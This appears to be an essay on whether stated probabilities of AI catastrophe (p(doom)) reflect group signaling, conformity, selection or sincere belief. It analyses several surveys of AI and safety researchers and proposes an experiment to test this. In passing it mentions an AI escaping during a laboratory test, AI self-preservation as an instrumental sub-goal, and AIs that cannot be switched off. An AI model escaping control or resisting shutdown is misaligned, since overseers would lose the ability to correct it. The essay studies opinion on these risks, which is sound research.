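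An influenced number is one the speaker sincerely believes but would not have reached in other company. For example, a researcher who believes 20% would have believed 2% after five years among skeptics. Fifty colleagues who influenced one another and all say 20% therefore provide much less evidence than fifty people who each reached that number independently.

Listeners can misread a sincere and possibly well-founded estimate as a sign of which group the speaker belongs to. *In partial defence of p(doom)* openly reads estimates this way. It infers from an estimate below 1% that an employee of a leading AI company probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways", while it treats an estimate of 80% as a reason to discuss what to do next. A comment by Vladimir Nesov under King's essay shows how such a reading can go wrong. Alice says 90% because she takes the question to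 be about humanity losing power. Bob thinks a loss of power is 95% likely, but he says 5% because he takes the question to be about extinction. Although they expect much the same future, each will take the other for an opponent.

Real cases can fall between these types. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organization recalls holding a p(doom) of 5% to 15% "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". At the time, the employee thought it ridiculous that an AI might decide to escape during a laboratory test. The employee could have reported that p(doom) without lying but didn't quite believe it, and a questionnaire would have recorded it as an ordinary credence.

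### Why honest estimates would cluster anyway

Members of a group can give similar numbers without anyone signaling or conforming. One reason is selection. Suppose that a tenth of computer scientists put the risk at 30%, the rest put it at 1%, and nobody ever changes their mind. If the worried ones are 20 times as likely to take a job in AI safety, the share of safety researchers who say 30% will be

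0.1 × 20 / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69%

Colleagues read the same papers and see the same experiments, which is a good reason for their estimates to be similar. People can also disagree because they started from different assumptions. Suppose two people begin at 10% and 0.1%, and both judge a new result to be three times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. If both update correctly, they move to 25% and 0.3%, which are still far apart.

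The explanations make different predictions about what a person will do in four situations.

| Why estimates cluster | Answers in private | Earns money for accuracy | Meets new evidence | Joins another community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Moves to the private belief | Moves to the private belief | Waits to see what the group says | Changes quickly |
| Influence | Stays | Moves a little, if money prompts second thoughts | Adopts the group's reading of it | Drifts over months or years |
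| Selection | Stays | Stays | Updates | Stays |
| Shared evidence | Stays | Stays | Updates, and outsiders who see it do too | Moves only on learning something new |
| Different assumptions | Stays | Stays | Updates, but the gap remains | Stays |

Collecting answers privately would reveal insincere estimates, but it would not distinguish a group's influence from the innocent explanations. To do that, researchers would have to track people's estimates as they change jobs, which nobody seems to have done. The 2022 tournament came closest, by putting experts and superforecasters on the same teams for part of a summer. Their estimates hardly converged, which is evidence against quick conformity. However, this may only be because people rarely conform to a group when they are there to argue with it.

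### AI researchers and the arguments they know

High estimates are common among AI researchers at large, which suggests that they aren't mainly a badge of one subculture. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, found that between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance. That count must include people who said exactly 10%, since no version of the question had a median above that. By the rule of thumb about "doomers", nearly half of these researchers qualify. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers feared the results leaned toward alarm and pointed out that organizations promoting effective altruism had helped to fund the group behind the survey. Funding could affect the questions or who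 replies, though not what respondents believe.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people who worked on machine learning or AI safety, of whom 111 replied. They said how well they knew certain ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5, but nobody gave a numerical p(doom).

Respondents who knew more of the safety literature were more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Respondents were also asked about scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn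 off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field concluded that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Group membership is also hard to separate from knowledge in this sample. Only about a tenth of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship program in Cambridge. The safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

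A more direct sign of group loyalty is that opinions with no logical connection go together, as in politics, where someone's view on guns predicts their view on taxes. Field found a cluster of linked opinions about AI, but most of them support one another logically. For example, anyone who thinks that AI will remain a tool, and that people can always switch it off, ought to think the risk is low. The statement with the weakest logical link to danger was that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake, and agreement with it correlated only minimally with the other beliefs. So the links between opinions in this survey don't look much like a sign of group loyalty, although safety researchers did agree with that statement more than the other groups did (4.29 against 3.29 for academics).

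Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but the change could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Field suggests that respondents may have been defensive. They may also have already known the arguments, or not considered five minutes of reading enough reason to change their minds.

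Among students, too, concern about extinction is associated with knowledge. About 40% of the undergraduates in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and those who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree (*p* = 0.005). Students are unlikely to learn in such a class to express concern as a sign of group membership, but worried students may also be more likely to enroll.

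### Differences inside the safety community

Estimates also vary greatly among people who work on AI safety. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports the 44 responses. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

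| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| People who named no employer | 45% | 35% |
| All 44 | 40% | 30% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, but a gap this large suggests that estimates do vary with employer. The gap doesn't show why. MIRI has long argued that AI is likely to be disastrous, so it attracts people who already agree, and working together may also reinforce their views.

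A second survey from about the same time helps show how much the average depends on who answers. Its 75 respondents gave a mean probability of 23% for existential catastrophe from AI, including deliberate misuse. Including misuse should have made the mean higher than Bensinger's. But only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger's figures imply a mean of about 37% among people who named an employer. If MIRI's share had been one in 43 and everyone's opinions had stayed the same, that mean would have been 29%. The second survey also offered a list of answers with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which can affect estimates too.

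Bensinger started the survey partly because he suspected that people understate their fears in public. A writer who calls a risk large seems like a crackpot, whereas calling it small but worth attention seems like sober science. One commenter noticed that they gave lower probabilities for the early arrival of advanced AI when the listener seemed likely to find high ones off-putting. Insincerity may therefore make the numbers people state outside the community too low. But another commenter's comparison of the survey with about 15 earlier estimates showed no simple pattern. Bensinger's results were around the fourth highest, as one would expect if people speak more freely in private, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had given lower figures.

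His survey wasn't a clean test of private opinion. He saw the respondents' names before removing them for publication, and he acknowledged that some people might have wanted to please a surveyor they knew was worried.

The survey allows a rough check on how much a listener can infer about a speaker's group from a number. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers at the five research organizations Bensinger originally meant to survey, 11 (58%) gave more than 10% on his other question, about the harm from doing too little technical safety research. Among AI researchers in general, 41% to 51% did so on a somewhat different question. A safety researcher is therefore only 1.1 to 1.4 times as likely as another AI researcher to answer above 10%, and there are far more of the other AI researchers. This makes "more than 10%" nearly useless as a sign of group membership, though a listener can infer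 more from an answer of 80%.

There is better evidence of influence on a related question, when advanced AI will arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* reports answers from 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of this debate takes place, who said in October 2022 whose opinion on that question they relied on most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long forecast on the subject. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Commenters suspected that people relied on others even more than they reported, because it is "cool" to have a view of one's own. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to name their source along with their number, and suggests that discussions of p(doom) probably need the same habit.

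### An evening at Harvard

The closest thing to a study of social influence on people's stated estimates of AI risk comes from a public lecture. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

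The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people whose answers changed, 29 went up.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

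Newcomers changed their estimates most, as we'd expect if the arguments persuaded them, because the others had already heard the arguments and allowed for them. We'd also expect this from conformity, since people without settled views are the easiest to sway in a room full of worried strangers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report higher numbers, which anonymity reduces but can't remove. There was no comparison group, and one of the two authors was the speaker. A second survey a few months later, with respondents at home, would have shown how much of the change lasted.

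The answers from before the talk are more informative. The audience started at about 50%, while the median AI researcher in 2023 gave 5% to a similar question without the assumption about unimpeded companies. Familiarity with the arguments can't explain the audience's high starting estimates, because it had no significant correlation with them. The simplest explanation is selection, since people who choose to attend a talk predicting human extinction are probably not a random sample.

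### Paying partisans to be accurate

Political scientists have long studied insincere survey answers. Democrats and Republicans often disagree in surveys about plain facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. To test whether respondents believe their answers, researchers pay some of them for correct ones. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013) describes an experiment in which each correct answer improved a respondent's chance of winning a gift card, and the gap between the parties shrank. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues made small payments both for correct answers and for "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap, and the results showed that people often recognize how little they know.

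Later work has made the effect look smaller. The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalyzed 44 studies with 242 questions and found that cheerleading accounts for about a quarter of survey bias, according to PoliSciData's summary, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Malka and Adelman, in *Expressive Survey Responding*, call the evidence for deliberate misreporting on divisive issues limited and ambiguous. A study reported in Dolan (2025), *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, suggests that Democrats' and Republicans' different views of the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere.

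Even when payment narrows a gap, it doesn't prove that anyone was lying. Many people have no opinion until a surveyor asks, and then guess in their party's favor. Payment may only make them guess more carefully. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *A Measurement Gap?*, found that gaps were about 40% smaller on questions without features that encourage guessing. *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, which reports four experiments in the United States and Israel, found that discouraging expressive answers brought opponents' answers closer together but didn't make them significantly more accurate. Some people had been hiding what they knew, but others had been right only because the partisan answer happened to be correct. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, concludes that the gaps often don't come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that their actual source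 is hard to identify.

These results make it plausible that some stated probabilities of doom are expressive. Someone who has never thought about the question can easily guess in the direction their friends would like. The size of the effect is much harder to carry over to AI, because politics has two parties with long histories and the survey questions have known answers. The worried group and the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration finished at 20% and 0.12%, a ratio of 167. If Graham's quarter did apply, removing it on a scale where each tenfold difference counts equally would leave a ratio of 46. Expressive answers would have to be far more common than in party politics to explain most of the disagreement about AI.

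Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't reveal whether their extinction estimates are signaling. If they can collect only by surviving, payment lowers their estimates whether or not they had been signaling. Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, rewards the conformity that the test is meant to detect. In the 2022 tournament, the most and least worried participants differed little on short-range questions, where they were paid for accuracy, but greatly on extinction, where they were not. Signaling would produce that pattern, but so would an honest disagreement about later decades.

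Another possible test is whether people make sacrifices consistent with their estimates. Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before its listing, and Wright mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who put his p(doom) at 70% and had left OpenAI in 2024 over its pace of development. People rarely give up such jobs over a number they don't believe. But staying doesn't prove insincerity. Goedecke describes a view, common among AI researchers, that the first superintelligence will stop all rival projects. A researcher who believes this and trusts their own laboratory more than the others has a reason to work harder the more frightened they are.

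### The case for asking anyway

*In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that people copy one another's numbers, play something like Keynes's beauty contest, and may hesitate to hold beliefs that those around them don't share. It still defends asking for a number, because the answer quickly shows where two people disagree and gives them a starting point for a useful conversation about their reasons. Both sides of the adversarial collaboration could say "I take the risk seriously", which would hide that their estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. Commenters on Yudkowsky's thread added that words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people, and that numbers can be checked against one another.

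A statement can signal group membership and still be true. An oncologist who says that smoking causes cancer is repeating the profession's consensus, and the consensus is correct. But group pressure makes a statement weaker evidence. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the hypothesis that AI is very dangerous, and thinks that a safety researcher would report a high probability of extinction 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. Hearing a high number should raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 33%. If social pressure means that the researcher would report a high number 60% of the time even if AI isn't very dangerous, the estimate should rise only to 14%. The reader should therefore discount the warning heavily, but not treat it as evidence of safety.

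The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread suggests that people could make their numbers less like signals of group membership by giving separate probabilities for doom if someone builds superintelligence soon with present methods, and for doom all things considered. It's harder to pick two such numbers by mood, and someone who gives 60% for the first and 15% for the second doesn't fit neatly into either camp.

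### An experiment that would test it

No published study appears to test signaling directly, which would require varying only the audience for people's estimates. The surveys compare groups that differ in many ways, and the Harvard study changed both the arguments people had heard and the company they were in together.

An organizer could recruit safety researchers, other AI researchers and superforecasters, and ask each for the probability of one exactly defined event by a stated date. Several months later, the organizer would ask again, after randomly telling some participants that their answers would be anonymous, some that safety researchers would see their names and answers, and some that prominent skeptics would. If people choose numbers for show, participants of the same type should give higher numbers when safety researchers will see them than when skeptics will, with the anonymous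 answers probably somewhere in between. If the answers match under all three conditions, insincerity does not explain them.

To test whether groups influence their members' estimates, the organizer could show some anonymous participants their own group's median and others the median of a different group with an equally good forecasting record. Someone else's estimate is evidence, so moving toward it is reasonable. But if participants moved much further toward their own group's median than others did toward the different group's, and stayed there a month later, that would suggest conformity. Separate readers could see the same written argument with either 2% or 40% attached and guess which group its author belongs to. Comparing their guesses with the author's actual group would show how often readers draw the wrong conclusion from a number.

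The comparison works only if the private answers are actually private, which they may not have been in Bensinger's survey. To ensure this, each person can flip a coin that nobody else sees. On heads they say "above 10%" whatever they think, and on tails they answer honestly. If 70% say "above 10%", about 50 of those 70 points come from people who flipped heads. The other 20 come from the half who answered honestly, so the true share is about 20 out of 50, or 40%. Nobody can tell whether a person who says "above 10%" believes it, but the organizer needs about three and a half times as many people for the same precision.

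The main obstacle is sample size. If participants' estimates typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, an experiment needs about 173 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an audience doubles the typical answer. Using participants' earlier answers as a baseline could cut this to about 62 per group, if those answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones. Testing three audiences would then require 186 people from each community, but Bensinger's whole mailing list in 2021 had about 117.
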